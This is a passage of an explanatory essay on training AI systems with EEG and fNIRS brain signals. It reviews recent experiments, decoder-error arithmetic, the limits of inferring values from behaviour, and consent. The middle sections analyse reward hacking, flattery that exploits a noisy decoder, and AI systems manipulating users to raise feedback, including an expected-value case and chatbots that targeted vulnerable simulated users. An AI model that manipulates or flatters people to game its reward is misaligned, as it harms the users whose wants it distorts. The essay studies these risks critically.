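The most serious objection is that people can be wrong on reflection too. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked some students to think about why they liked or disliked each of several posters, then let all the students choose one to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons chose humorous posters over art prints more often than the other students did, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. One explanation is that people favour qualities that are easy to put into words. A woman who has to explain why she prefers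 one reply to another might choose A because "it found three faults" is easier to say than "B sounded like me".

When people reflect, they can also repeat what they have learned from a bad society. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck, through his sympathy, is responding to good moral reasons that he misses in his considered judgement. If he had followed a rule that always put reflection above feeling, he would have betrayed his friend.

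These cases undermine the claim that reflection is always right, but they don't show that brain signals should be the authority instead. A recording of Huck's distress wouldn't have shown whether it came from sympathy or from fear of getting caught. Asking people again after they have lived with a choice is a more practical remedy, and it exposed the students' mistake about the posters. An assistant could do the same. If the woman asked for harsh criticism in March and says in June that it made her stop applying for jobs, the assistant has good reason to change how it helps her, whatever the headset recorded in March.

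## Can an AI be trained on brain signals?

An AI can be trained on brain signals, at least for simple tasks. Since 2025, engineers have used brain recordings to help a simulated robot arm move objects, a simulated car avoid crashes and a small language model write more favourable film reviews. But in most of these experiments, the decoder learned to detect something other than what the person wanted, such as whether a robot was failing. The AI also usually learned from old recordings, or from a model that predicts brain responses, rather than from someone wearing a headset at the time.

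### From a recording to a reward

Much of this work relies on the error-related potential, a brief EEG response that appears when a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. The response is involuntary, so an observer could in principle correct a robot without pressing anything. In 2017 Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used EEG to correct a robot's mistakes in real time. By 2020, when *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* appeared, researchers were also using such signals to train software agents, mostly in mazes and other simple simulated tasks.

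*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes a more recent system that follows the usual steps. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it in a marked place without hitting nearby objects.

1. **Record.** The EEG came from an older experiment, in which 12 people wearing 32 electrodes watched a robot that sometimes did something unexpected.
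2. **Clean.** Kim and colleagues kept only the frequencies between 1 and 20 cycles per second, which removes slow drifts and much of the interference from muscles.
3. **Cut.** They divided the recording into two-second windows, each lined up with the moment when the viewer could see what the robot was doing.
4. **Decode.** A small neural network estimated the probability p that a window contained an error-related potential.
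5. **Convert to a reward.** The reward for the robot's action was r = 1 − p. If the decoder was 90% sure of an error, the action earned 0.1.
6. **Update.** A learning algorithm adjusted the arm's behaviour to earn more reward.

Kim and colleagues combined the brain reward with rewards for the task itself, such as a penalty for collisions. In outline,

total reward = task reward + w × (1 − p),

where w determines how much the brain signal counts.

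To see how decoder mistakes affect the robot, suppose the decoder only answers yes or no. Let h be the share of wrong moves that it flags as errors, and f the share of right moves that it flags by mistake. Leaving out the task reward and the weight, a right move earns 1 − f on average and a wrong move earns 1 − h, so

average advantage of a right move = h − f.

With a perfect decoder the advantage is 1. It falls to 0.6 if h is 80% and f is 20%, and to 0.3 if h is 65% and f is 35%. Random mistakes slow learning, but the robot can still learn to prefer right moves. Halving the advantage at least quadruples the number of observations it needs to tell right from wrong with the same confidence.

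The decoder's mistakes do more damage when their rate depends on the robot's move. Suppose the best route to the can looks odd, so the decoder flags it 60% of the time, while a clumsier route looks familiar and is flagged 50% of the time. The best route then gets an average reward of 0.4 and the clumsy one 0.5. The robot will learn to take the clumsy route, and more training will make it do so more consistently.

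Engineers have to cut the recording into windows, which also limits where the method works. A robot's wrong move happens at a definite moment, so they know which two seconds to examine. The woman reading an AI's comments on her cover letter might object to one word, a whole paragraph or the tone of the reply, so there is no obvious place to cut her recording.

### Robot arms, games and simulated driving

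In the last third of training, the EEG-guided arm completed its task in 39% of attempts. An arm that was rewarded only for finishing, and penalised for collisions, never succeeded. A third arm, with a detailed reward the researchers wrote by hand, succeeded in 54% of attempts. Kim and colleagues call the EEG-guided arm's performance comparable to the third arm's, which is generous, although results varied widely from run to run.

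Most of the decoders were right between 70% and 90% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Each was trained on the other 11 people's recordings, so nobody needed a personal calibration session. Even the weaker decoders helped the arm learn, as we would expect from the formula. The arm learned fastest with the largest of the three weights the researchers tried. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) likewise found that EEG feedback sped up learning in an arm reaching past obstacles, though the final success rate was only sometimes higher than with a reward given just for finishing the task.

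The decoder's labels recorded whether the robot in the older experiment had made an error. None of the 12 viewers saw the simulated arm. The replayed recordings could guide the arm only if the system already had some rule for telling when it was making a mistake, and used that rule to choose which kind of recording to play. So the experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from a noisy decoder, but it doesn't show whether the arm would have learned anything from viewers' reactions to its own movements.

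Santaniello and colleagues used fNIRS and tried to detect how badly a software agent was playing as well as whether it was failing. They scored their decoders with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged moments that really were bad) with recall (the share of bad moments that the decoder flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The average F1 was 67% with two classes, good and poor play, compared with 50% for guessing. With a third class for the worst play, it was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing.

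These scores come from people whose other recordings had helped train the decoders. For new people, the averages were about 49% and 29%, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the decoders on a fifth of a new person's data raised the averages to about 55% and 41%. The two-class decoder's 17% gain was relative to a low starting score and left it only about five points above chance.

They also trained decoders to estimate the size of the agent's error. When people played the games themselves, these decoders explained 81% of the variation in error size on average. For new players of one game, they explained 1%, which rose to 23% after fine-tuning. Differences between people's brains could contribute to this drop, but so could overlapping data. Each window of data lasted five to seven seconds and began a second or two after the previous one. If neighbouring windows ended up in both the training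 data and the test data, a decoder could score well by recognising near-copies, much as the snack models recognised pretzels.

The labels measured how far the agent was from near-optimal play, so a decoder might match them without detecting the viewer's opinion. In the robot task, "suboptimal" meant a smooth movement to the wrong place, while "worst-case" meant jerky movements or a thrown block. A brain response to sudden motion would help a decoder distinguish the two, whatever the viewer thought of them.

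Santaniello and colleagues didn't use their decoders to train an agent, but the July 2026 follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, did so with recordings from 21 people. A simulated robot arm practised moving a cube and also learned from moves that participants had watched or controlled earlier. The arm learned faster when the decoder's output adjusted its estimates of each action's long-term reward. Using the output to decide which moves to study more often helped a little, and adding it to the reward had no effect.

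That last result seems to conflict with the success of the EEG-guided arm. The results probably differ because only the fNIRS robot could make progress without brain signals. The finish-only arm in the EEG experiment learned nothing, so almost any informative signal would have helped. The fNIRS robot used a method that learns from failed attempts by treating wherever the cube ended up as if it had been the goal. The brain signal also helped only early on, until the robot was succeeding in about 20% of its attempts.

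When the researchers randomly corrupted the decoder's output, the gains shrank, which is good evidence that the gains came from information in that output. But they already had a label for how good each recorded move was, and they didn't test how much better it would have worked to give the robot those labels directly, without the decoder's errors. They acknowledge that the labels may not match what participants thought of the robot and recommend finding labels that capture people's preferences more directly.

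In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did not use a headset during training. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator while wearing EEG electrodes, and analysed data from 20, excluding 12 who had motion sickness or didn't engage enough with the task. When the car ahead braked suddenly, drivers' EEG showed a peak 300 to 500 milliseconds later. This response, known as the P3, is larger for unexpected events.

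The researchers split these responses into a larger half and a smaller half. They then trained a network to predict from images of the road which half a driver's response would fall into. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. While a simulated car learned to drive, part of its reward came from this network, which penalised scenes that would probably produce a large response. The car's training therefore used predictions of the brain signal, with no live recording.

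In the braking scenario, the car trained on brain signals scored 79 out of 100. A car trained without human feedback scored 16, and one trained by ordinary RLHF, on people's choices between pairs of video clips, scored 66. At a left turn, the brain-signal car scored 57, the car trained without feedback scored 45, and the RLHF car scored 49. Each score is an average of five training runs, and the runs in the braking scenario varied so much that the brain-signal car's lead over the RLHF car could be chance.

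The labels here were the sizes of brain responses, which reflect surprise and effort more than approval. Penalising surprise makes sense when it usually means danger, as it does when the car ahead brakes. But a passenger who enjoys fast mountain roads might produce large responses on the routes she likes. A network trained without EEG to spot a braking car might have worked just as well, and Zhuang and colleagues didn't compare their method with one.

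### Images and text

Zhang and colleagues' image-generation system uses live EEG, but it doesn't train the AI models or change their weights. When a user looks at a generated image, a decoder estimates from her EEG the probability that she is satisfied. If the estimate is at least 50%, the system stops. Otherwise, a second AI model compares the image with the original request and rewrites the prompt to generate a new one, up to five times.

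With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the image generator, the share of images that satisfied users rose from 65% to 92%. With Stable Diffusion XL, a weaker open model, it rose from 3% to 28%. Much of these large gains may come from the extra attempts. If every new image independently had a 65% chance of satisfying the user, at least one of six images would do so 99.8% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that can't count will keep failing on a prompt such as "seven ice cubes and three coins". But the second AI model can spot a wrong number of coins without EEG data. To measure what the brain signal added, the researchers would have needed to test a version of the system that revised images without it.

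The decoder had at least learned from people's own ratings, but other systems use brain signals for different purposes. *BrainFocus* (Peng, Lu and Chen, 2026) uses EEG to choose which part of an image an AI model should examine. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searches for images that produce a chosen pattern of brain activity, and runs much of the search on a model that predicts EEG because live recording is expensive. For its attempt to change how people felt, it used participants' own ratings instead of EEG.

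Harada and Oseki (2025) ran the main experiment on language models, reported in *Cognitive Feedback*. They used existing EEG recordings of 12 people who had read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews. Each sentence was already labeled positive, neutral or negative. Harada and Oseki paired the sentences and treated the positive one in each pair as preferred. They trained a decoder to pick the preferred sentence from the text and the reader's EEG, then used its choices to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by direct preference optimization.

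| What the decoder received | Correct choices (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

Adding EEG improved the decoder's performance by 3.6 percentage points over text alone, and by 2.5 points in a second version of the decoder. GPT-2 then learned to write more positive reviews, about as well as when it learned from people's explicit ratings of the same sentences. The trained model was sometimes too positive. For example, it answered "Absolutely!" when given the start of a sentence asking whether we really need a 77-minute film on some subject.

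The readers saw one sentence at a time and tried to work out whether the review was positive, rather than choosing between sentences, so their EEG may reflect their understanding of the reviewer's opinion. The decoder would count a glowing review as "preferred" even if the reader hated the film or found the review badly written. Harada and Oseki describe the method as removing the need for explicit labels, but in each round of their test they trained the decoder on nine-tenths of the labelled sentences and used it to score the rest. The method would save work only if a decoder trained once could handle many more unlabelled recordings.

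The 2026 dataset *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* comes closer to the cover-letter example. Researchers recorded the EEG of 21 participants as they compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle both images and text. The recordings contained information about which answer people preferred, and matched human preference labels better than AI-generated labels did. But adding EEG to existing reward models did not improve their performance.

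The EEG consistently outperformed random noise, but that is an easy test to pass. Adding noise to Harada and Oseki's decoder reduced its accuracy by about four points, so a signal could outperform noise and still make a decoder less accurate.

The experiments differ most in what the decoders learned to recognise:

| Experiment | Labels for the decoder | What guided the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a robot had made an error | Replayed EEG |
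| Santaniello and colleagues | Distance from near-optimal play | Nothing; they trained no AI |
| Offline fNIRS follow-up | Distance from near-optimal play | Recorded fNIRS |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Size of the brain response | A network predicting that response from images |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each person's own ratings | Live EEG, with no change to the AI's weights |
| Harada and Oseki | Whether a review was positive | Recorded EEG combined with text |
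| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | Preferences between two answers | Nothing; researchers tested EEG as an addition to reward models |

Only two of the seven used people's judgements of AI outputs as labels, and neither used the resulting decoder to train an AI. None of the experiments in the table that did train an AI used a live signal.

### Does it save effort?

Rating AI outputs is tedious, and many of these researchers hope that passive recording will make it less so. Participants in the fNIRS experiment reported a lower workload when they watched an agent than when they controlled it, although some called watching "boring". But a person has to look at an output before her brain can react to it, and looking or reading often takes much longer than pressing a button. Someone who spends a minute reading a chatbot's reply saves about a second by not clicking.

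In the driving experiment, the RLHF and EEG versions took similar amounts of people's time, but EEG also needed a laboratory. For the RLHF version, three people made 2,000 comparisons in about 10 hours, or 18 seconds per comparison. For the EEG version, each participant completed four six-minute sessions in the braking scenario alone, which comes to eight hours of recording for the 20 people in the analysis. That total excludes the time to fit 64 electrodes and the sessions of the 12 people whose data the researchers couldn't use.

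Labels from a decoder are also worth less than the judgements it tries to reproduce. Suppose people are almost evenly split between two replies, and a developer wants to know which is slightly more popular. If a decoder reproduces their choices with accuracy a, and its errors are random, the developer needs about

1 / (2a − 1)²

decoded choices to learn as much as from one click. At 81% accuracy that is 2.6 decoded choices per click, and at 60% it is 25. A decoded choice would therefore have to cost less than two-fifths as much as a click in the first case, and less than a twenty-fifth in the second.

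Brain signals could be worth collecting if people already wore a suitable headset for some other reason, because recording each further reaction would take almost no extra effort or expense. They might also be worthwhile when stopping to give a rating would disrupt the task, such as working alongside a moving robot.

Calibration also takes time. Zhang and colleagues report that their decoder's performance is still limited without calibration for each user. They needed a session of about an hour and a half to collect 130 trials from each person, and used at most 100 of them. Calibration can be much shorter, but the results may then be poor. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), each task in the fNIRS experiment lasted two to five minutes. Fine-tuning on a fifth of that data, at most a minute per task, left the two-class decoder only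 slightly better than guessing.

Pretraining a decoder on large collections of other people's EEG can reduce the amount of new data it needs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a pretrained network reached 81%, while one trained from scratch reached 70%. A general AI model that could read anybody's EEG would be more convenient, but current models do this poorly. In the benchmark *EEGProbe* (November 2026), the best of 11 general models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 41.6 out of 100 on questions about EEG recordings.

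Some supporters accept that brain data will remain expensive. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which developers would reserve scarce recordings for a few especially valuable steps in training a large model. He suggests that the recordings could contain information about people's values that their ratings leave out. The proposal is theoretical, and Donoso works for a neurotechnology company. The results from *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* give the proposal little support so far, since extra information about preferences should have improved the reward models in that kind of setting.

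### Fast reactions and people who can't press a button

EEG can register a reaction within a fraction of a second, which would be useful for stopping a robot before it does harm. But an error-related potential appears only after the person has noticed the mistake, which may be too late. False alarms are also a serious problem when mistakes are rare. Suppose a robot makes 5 wrong moves in every 100, and its decoder flags 80% of wrong moves and 20% of right ones. It will flag 4 wrong moves and 19 right ones. If the robot stopped at every flag, about five in six stops would be unnecessary. The same decoder could still be useful during training, because random false alarms average out over many moves.

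The time it takes to decode a choice matters less for people who can't speak or move, since they can't click instead. If the decoder's errors were independent, taking the majority of five readings of the same image would raise its accuracy from 81% to about 95%. Each viewing took participants 11 seconds, including the blank fixation screen and the prompt, so five would take about a minute.

However, Zhang and colleagues' decoder analysed the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the participant pressed "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". For patients who can't press a button, the decoder would have to time its analysis from when the image appeared, which might make it less accurate.

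The fNIRS researchers also hope to help people with motor or speech impairments, but their participants were 19 to 27 years old and able to use a keyboard or game controller. A test with patients should compare the decoder with the communication aids they already have. Many people who are almost completely paralysed can still move their eyes, and an eye tracker lets them choose words as well as answer yes or no. A decoder would be most valuable to people who can't reliably use an eye tracker.

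## Would brain data make AI better aligned?

Some researchers and company founders hope that brain data could help with alignment, as well as helping people who can't speak or click. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, even once those systems are far more capable than people. Brain data could plausibly help an AI detect when it has misunderstood someone. The case that it would help align far more capable systems is weaker, because someone still has to decide which brain responses count as wants, and an AI trained to produce a response may learn to do so without serving the person.

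### Who expects it to help

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who soon afterwards became head of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the brain research on value for a general audience in two posts. In *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* he promised to consider how this research could inform work on "Friendly AI", an early name for AI that reliably benefits people. In *The Neuroscience of Desire* he described evidence that particular neurons encode subjective value, but left the lessons for AI to a later post. Neither post proposed training AI on brain recordings.

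The most detailed research plan is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024). Two of its eight proposals are relevant here. One is to fine-tune AI systems on brain data, partly so that they represent the world more as people do. The other is to work out the brain's loss and reward functions, the quantities that its learning reduces or increases. Mineault and colleagues call many of the proposals embryonic, and ask whether humans are a safe model to copy, given that people wage war and favour their own family, party or race. They propose copying only the beneficial properties, but recordings alone can't show which properties those are.

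Founders of brain-interface companies make bolder claims. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) collects several. In 2017 Elon Musk, founder of the implant company Neuralink, said that an AI linked closely enough to you would be part of you rather than "other". The same year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a merge between people and machines "probably our best-case scenario". Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain recordings made without surgery into text. She predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to AIs mainly by thinking.

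*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain interfaces, makes the strongest claim. It argues that these interfaces would let AI learn people's values directly instead of inferring them from what people write and make. Pugnet calls this approach "alignment-by-integration" because it connects an AI to human values and intentions. He contrasts it with "alignment-by-control", which constrains an AI from outside and which he expects to work for only a few more years.

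Altman has since co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. OpenAI joined its funding round in January, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites an estimate of $252 million for the round. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI argued that technology becomes more useful whenever people can express their intent more directly. But Altman isn't relying on a merge alone. He also supports what Pugnet calls control. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that in November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up.

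Much of this enthusiasm is about sending instructions, which is a different task from learning values. Vance, in *The Merge*, describes Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. The implant records from his motor cortex and lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. He sees at once when the cursor goes to the wrong place, but he might not find out for years if an AI misread his values. A faster link would also not help someone who asks for the wrong thing.

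### Why behaviour isn't enough

The best theoretical argument for brain data starts from a limit on what anyone can learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. Her reward function, R, is a score for how much she wants each outcome. Her planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour, π, is then

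p(R) = π.

An AI can observe π, but not p or R, so it has one equation with two unknowns. Suppose the woman with the cover letter always picks the critical reply, A, over the flattering one, B. At least three explanations fit every click:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A more than B | She picks what she wants most | A |
| B more than A | She picks what she wants least | A |
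| Both equally | She picks critical replies out of habit | A |

Recording more of her clicks wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows what she would do in every possible situation. Even then, it can't infer what she wants from her behaviour alone, because whatever wants we attribute to her, we can invent a planner that ignores them and produces her actual behaviour.

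When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program can turn "she wants A and picks the best" into "she wants B and picks the worst" by adding two minus signs, one to her wants and one to her planner. The two explanations are therefore about equally simple, although they would lead an AI to give opposite replies.

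Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the truth. A realistic account of a person has to describe her biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats everything she does as what she wants, including her mistakes, can omit those details. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about opposites for any reasonable programming language, but argue only informally that realistic accounts are more complex.

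If an AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, the person could have wants for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

People still understand one another, and often agree on who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. For example, the second row of the table seems silly because we assume that people usually try to get what they want. They hope that an AI given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

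### Does a recording supply the missing assumption?

Muehlhauser described valuation and choice as separate steps in the brain. Some areas encode what each option is worth, and others compare the options, with enough random variation that people sometimes choose what they value less. If he is right, a recording of the valuation step would reveal R, and any mismatch between R and the person's behaviour would reveal their mistakes.

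Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside does work. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one hand he could hold would beat hers. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals both explain her call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence.

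But unlike variables in code, brain activity has no readable names. Someone has to establish which activity stands for the money, which for Bob and which for wanting. A decoder infers this from what people have chosen or said, so brain data wouldn't let an AI learn values "directly", as Pugnet hopes it would.

The trick with the minus signs also applies to brain data. Suppose activity in some region is higher for A, and the woman picks A. We could say that the activity measures wanting and she picks what she wants most, or that it measures dread and she picks what she dreads most. Every recording and click fits both accounts. We reject the second because we assume that people usually go after what they want, which is the same assumption we already needed to interpret her clicks.

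Brain data therefore changes which assumption researchers have to make, but that can still be progress. When the order in which juices were offered swayed monkeys' choices, for example, brain recordings gave researchers a reason to attribute the effect to how the monkeys chose between the juices rather than how they valued them. Behaviour alone couldn't have provided that reason. But the researchers had to assume that the signals captured everything the monkeys cared about.

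The new assumption, that certain brain activity tracks value, is easier to test than a general claim about human rationality. Researchers can check it on choices people make when calm. But as with the recovering alcoholic, it may fail during a craving, when brain data would be most useful to an AI.

### What happens when an AI optimises a noisy signal

Suppose the assumption is right, but the decoder's score is only weakly related to what the woman wants, with a correlation of 0.2 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If both follow a bell curve, the decoder would pick the better of two replies about 56% of the time. That happens to match the accuracy of predictions from the medial prefrontal cortex in Levy's experiment with household goods.

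Now an AI writes 100 replies and sends her the one with the highest score. We can measure both the scores and her true preferences in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical distance from the average. The highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Her expected gain is

correlation × score of the chosen reply = 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

The score suggests an outstanding reply, but she gets one that is only somewhat better than average. Writing more replies increases the gap:

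| Replies to choose from | Score of the best one | What she actually gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 |

Random error of this kind wastes effort and makes the AI look better than it is, but it doesn't make the reply worse than one picked at random.

If all the error in the example is random, averaging 25 independent readings of each reply raises the correlation from 0.2 to about 0.71 and her gain from 0.5 to about 1.8. But she can see each reply for the first time only once. Readings from 25 different people would show only what the group prefers on average.

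Averaging doesn't remove systematic error. If half of the error variance came from the decoder always giving extra credit for praise, no number of readings could raise the correlation above 0.28 or her gain above 0.7.

Systematic error can also make stronger optimisation harmful. Let q be the amount of praise in a reply, and suppose that

value to her = 4q − q²

decoder's score = value to her + 6q.

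A little praise helps, and the value to her rises from 0 to 4 as q rises from 0 to 2. But the score keeps rising until q reaches 5, where the value to her is −5. An AI that adjusted its replies slightly to raise the score would improve them, but one that maximised the score would leave her worse off than if it had never praised her. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a real case in which an AI playing a boat-racing game got a high score by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course.

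Clicks and ratings also have systematic errors. Developers usually limit the effect of these errors by penalizing an AI for drifting too far from the original model, and they could do the same with brain signals. They could also combine brain signals with ratings. If the two had different errors, an AI would have more trouble finding replies that exploited both. Combining them may not help against flattery, since praise could easily raise both a user's rating and her brain response.

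### When the AI learns to cause the reaction

In these examples the woman's wants stay the same. An assistant that talks to her every day could change them, or at least change how she reacts. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

They also show why an AI that is trying to satisfy someone's preferences might manipulate her. Suppose it is 99% sure that only her original wants matter, but allows a 1% chance that whatever she wants after being manipulated is what counts. If it leaves her alone, it expects to provide 10 points of satisfaction. It could instead persuade her to want something very easy to supply, such as constant reassurance. That would provide 100 points if her new wants count and 9.5 if her original ones do. The expected total from manipulating her is

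0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4,

which is higher than 10. The AI comes out ahead even though it thinks her new wants almost certainly don't count.

A brain signal could speed up this loop by letting the AI see within seconds how she responds to a sentence, without waiting for a rating. The AI might also detect responses that she hasn't noticed herself. Some of these responses would be easy to exploit. Muehlhauser's post advises readers to lower their expectations, because the brain produces a reward signal when an experience turns out better than expected. An AI trained on that signal could lower its users' expectations by promising little, or by making some replies worse so that the next good one comes as a surprise.

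Nobody has tested whether an AI trained on brain signals would do this to real users. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained in 2024 on feedback from simulated users. Some learned to manipulate users into giving good feedback. Even when no more than 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. Brain recordings would make that kind of targeting easier if they revealed who was lonely or easily swayed.

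A 2025 audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm by Smitha Milli and colleagues provides evidence from real people. The algorithm favoured posts that users were likely to click, like or share. It showed them more posts that were emotional and hostile to their political opponents than a chronological feed did. Users said that these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts it picked to those in the chronological feed. The audit is good evidence that quick reactions can lead a system away from what people say they want. It didn't test whether the algorithm changed users' tastes over time, so it supports only part of the worry about feedback loops.

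The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, raised that worry about brain data on 8 September 2026 in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. The Group argues that systems combining AI with neurotechnology differ fundamentally from ordinary digital ones. They could infer hidden mental states, tailor their influence to each person and shape how people think through continuous feedback. The Group compares their potential to that of large language models, which both draw on and shape people's thoughts and preferences. It accepts that many of these capabilities are unevenly developed, and asks for regulation proportionate to what the technology can do now and could plausibly do later.

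For this reason, the Group wants regulators to look beyond the privacy of individual recordings and consider the whole infrastructure, including the devices, models, cloud services and business practices. A company could have permission for every recording it holds and still build a system that steers its users. *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the Group's recommendations, which include protecting people from disproportionate control when others use inferences from their neural data in decisions with serious consequences. *Cognitive integrity*, from the European think tank CFG, also counts business models among the ways that AI systems affect how people think. A headset maker that earns money from time spent with a chatbot would have a reason to reward responses that keep people talking.

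The statement is a judgement by experts about where the technology could lead and presents no new experimental evidence. Still, others besides regulators have raised the concern. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which promotes closer ties between neuroscience and AI, warns that systems designed to model emotions could manipulate their users.

### Work that the person can't judge

AI systems now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Suppose one gives the woman 5,000 lines of code for a website, with a security flaw on line 3,112. She doesn't notice the flaw, so her brain doesn't respond to it. If her reaction is equally likely with or without the flaw, a recording of it contains no information about the flaw, however good the headset is.

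An experienced programmer might do better, because code can seem wrong to her before she can say why. Suppose one program in ten has a serious flaw, and she feels uneasy reading 30% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. When a decoder detects unease, the chance of a flaw rises from 10% to about 14%. That could justify another look, but testing the code would probably reveal more. Training an AI to reduce her unease would also be risky, because it could do so by writing code that looks familiar, whether or not the code is safe.

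Plans with distant effects have a similar problem. If an AI proposes changes to a city's water supply, residents can only react to what they imagine will happen. A brain recording may show how they feel about a description of the plan, which the AI may have written. It can't show what they will think after ten dry summers, because they haven't formed those opinions yet. Developers could wait and record people's reactions to the results, but by then people could say what they thought.

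These cases matter most for the long-range claims. As AI becomes more capable, people will be unable to judge a growing share of its work by looking at it. Pugnet sees the slow link between people and machines as the central problem, but a faster link can transmit only what the person already knows or feels.

### What supporters can reply

A noisy brain signal can still be useful when combined with other information. Bashkansky compares it to GPS in a city, where a rough signal becomes useful once the phone also has a map and a planned route. For brain signals, she likens the map to a language model and the context of the conversation. She also reports that Conduit's predictions keep improving by about the same amount each time the hours of data are multiplied by a fixed factor.

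More data should reduce the decoder's random errors. But when the signal is weak, a decoder that relies on a language model will tend to fill the gaps with what people usually mean. This would work well for ordinary requests but badly for people with unusual wishes. Conduit also trains its models to predict text that people wrote, so a perfect version would give an AI what someone was about to say. It would be a quicker way to state a preference, but it would have the usual faults of stated preferences.

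Supporters of merging can reply that manipulation makes no sense once the AI is part of the person. Musk compared the relationship between an AI and the cortex to the one between the cortex and the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and drives. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since people often use their judgement to override their urges, for example when dieting, and an AI might override us in the same way. A closer link could also carry influence in both directions. Bashkansky hopes that by 2030 Conduit will be working on devices that write to the brain as well as read from it. With such a device, an AI optimizing for a particular brain response could produce it directly, without doing anything useful.

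The most convincing reply is to use the signal as a warning of possible error instead of as a reward. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) describes a system that detects a "that's not what I meant" response in a person's brainwaves, so that an AI can try again after a misunderstanding. This use requires far less of the signal, which only has to indicate that something may have gone wrong, not how much the person wants something. The person can then explain the problem.

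Keeping the signal out of training also gives the AI less opportunity to exploit the signal's errors. But an AI that keeps revising its answer until the light goes off is still selecting answers for their effect on the light, even if nobody calls that training. A few revisions do little harm compared with millions of rounds of training, but the problem would return if developers trained the next model on the answers that turned the light off. A safer design would have the AI ask the woman what was wrong and learn only from her answer.

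Developers could also use brain recordings to check an AI trained on ratings. If an assistant's ratings went up while volunteers' recordings showed more signs of frustration, developers would have reason to investigate. The check would become less informative each time they used it to choose which version to release. A lack of frustration would also be only weak evidence that the AI had done well, because volunteers wouldn't react to a flaw they hadn't noticed.

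## Can people meaningfully consent to having their wants read from their brains?

People can meaningfully consent to a narrow use of their brain recordings if they understand its purpose and can easily stop it. Consenting to open-ended reading of one's wants is much harder, because someone wearing a headset can't withhold individual reactions, and nobody can tell her everything that people will be able to extract from the recording with later decoders. The case for reading brain signals is stronger when a person can barely communicate in any other way, because refusing to read them may mean ignoring her.

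### How a brain signal differs from a click

When the woman with the cover letter clicks A, she chooses to disclose one thing and knows what it is. She can also keep her opinion to herself by clicking neither reply. But a headset records her brain signals for as long as she wears it. If she notices a mistake, an error-related potential appears whether or not she wants anyone to know she noticed, and she can't share her reaction to the second paragraph while withholding her reaction to the third.

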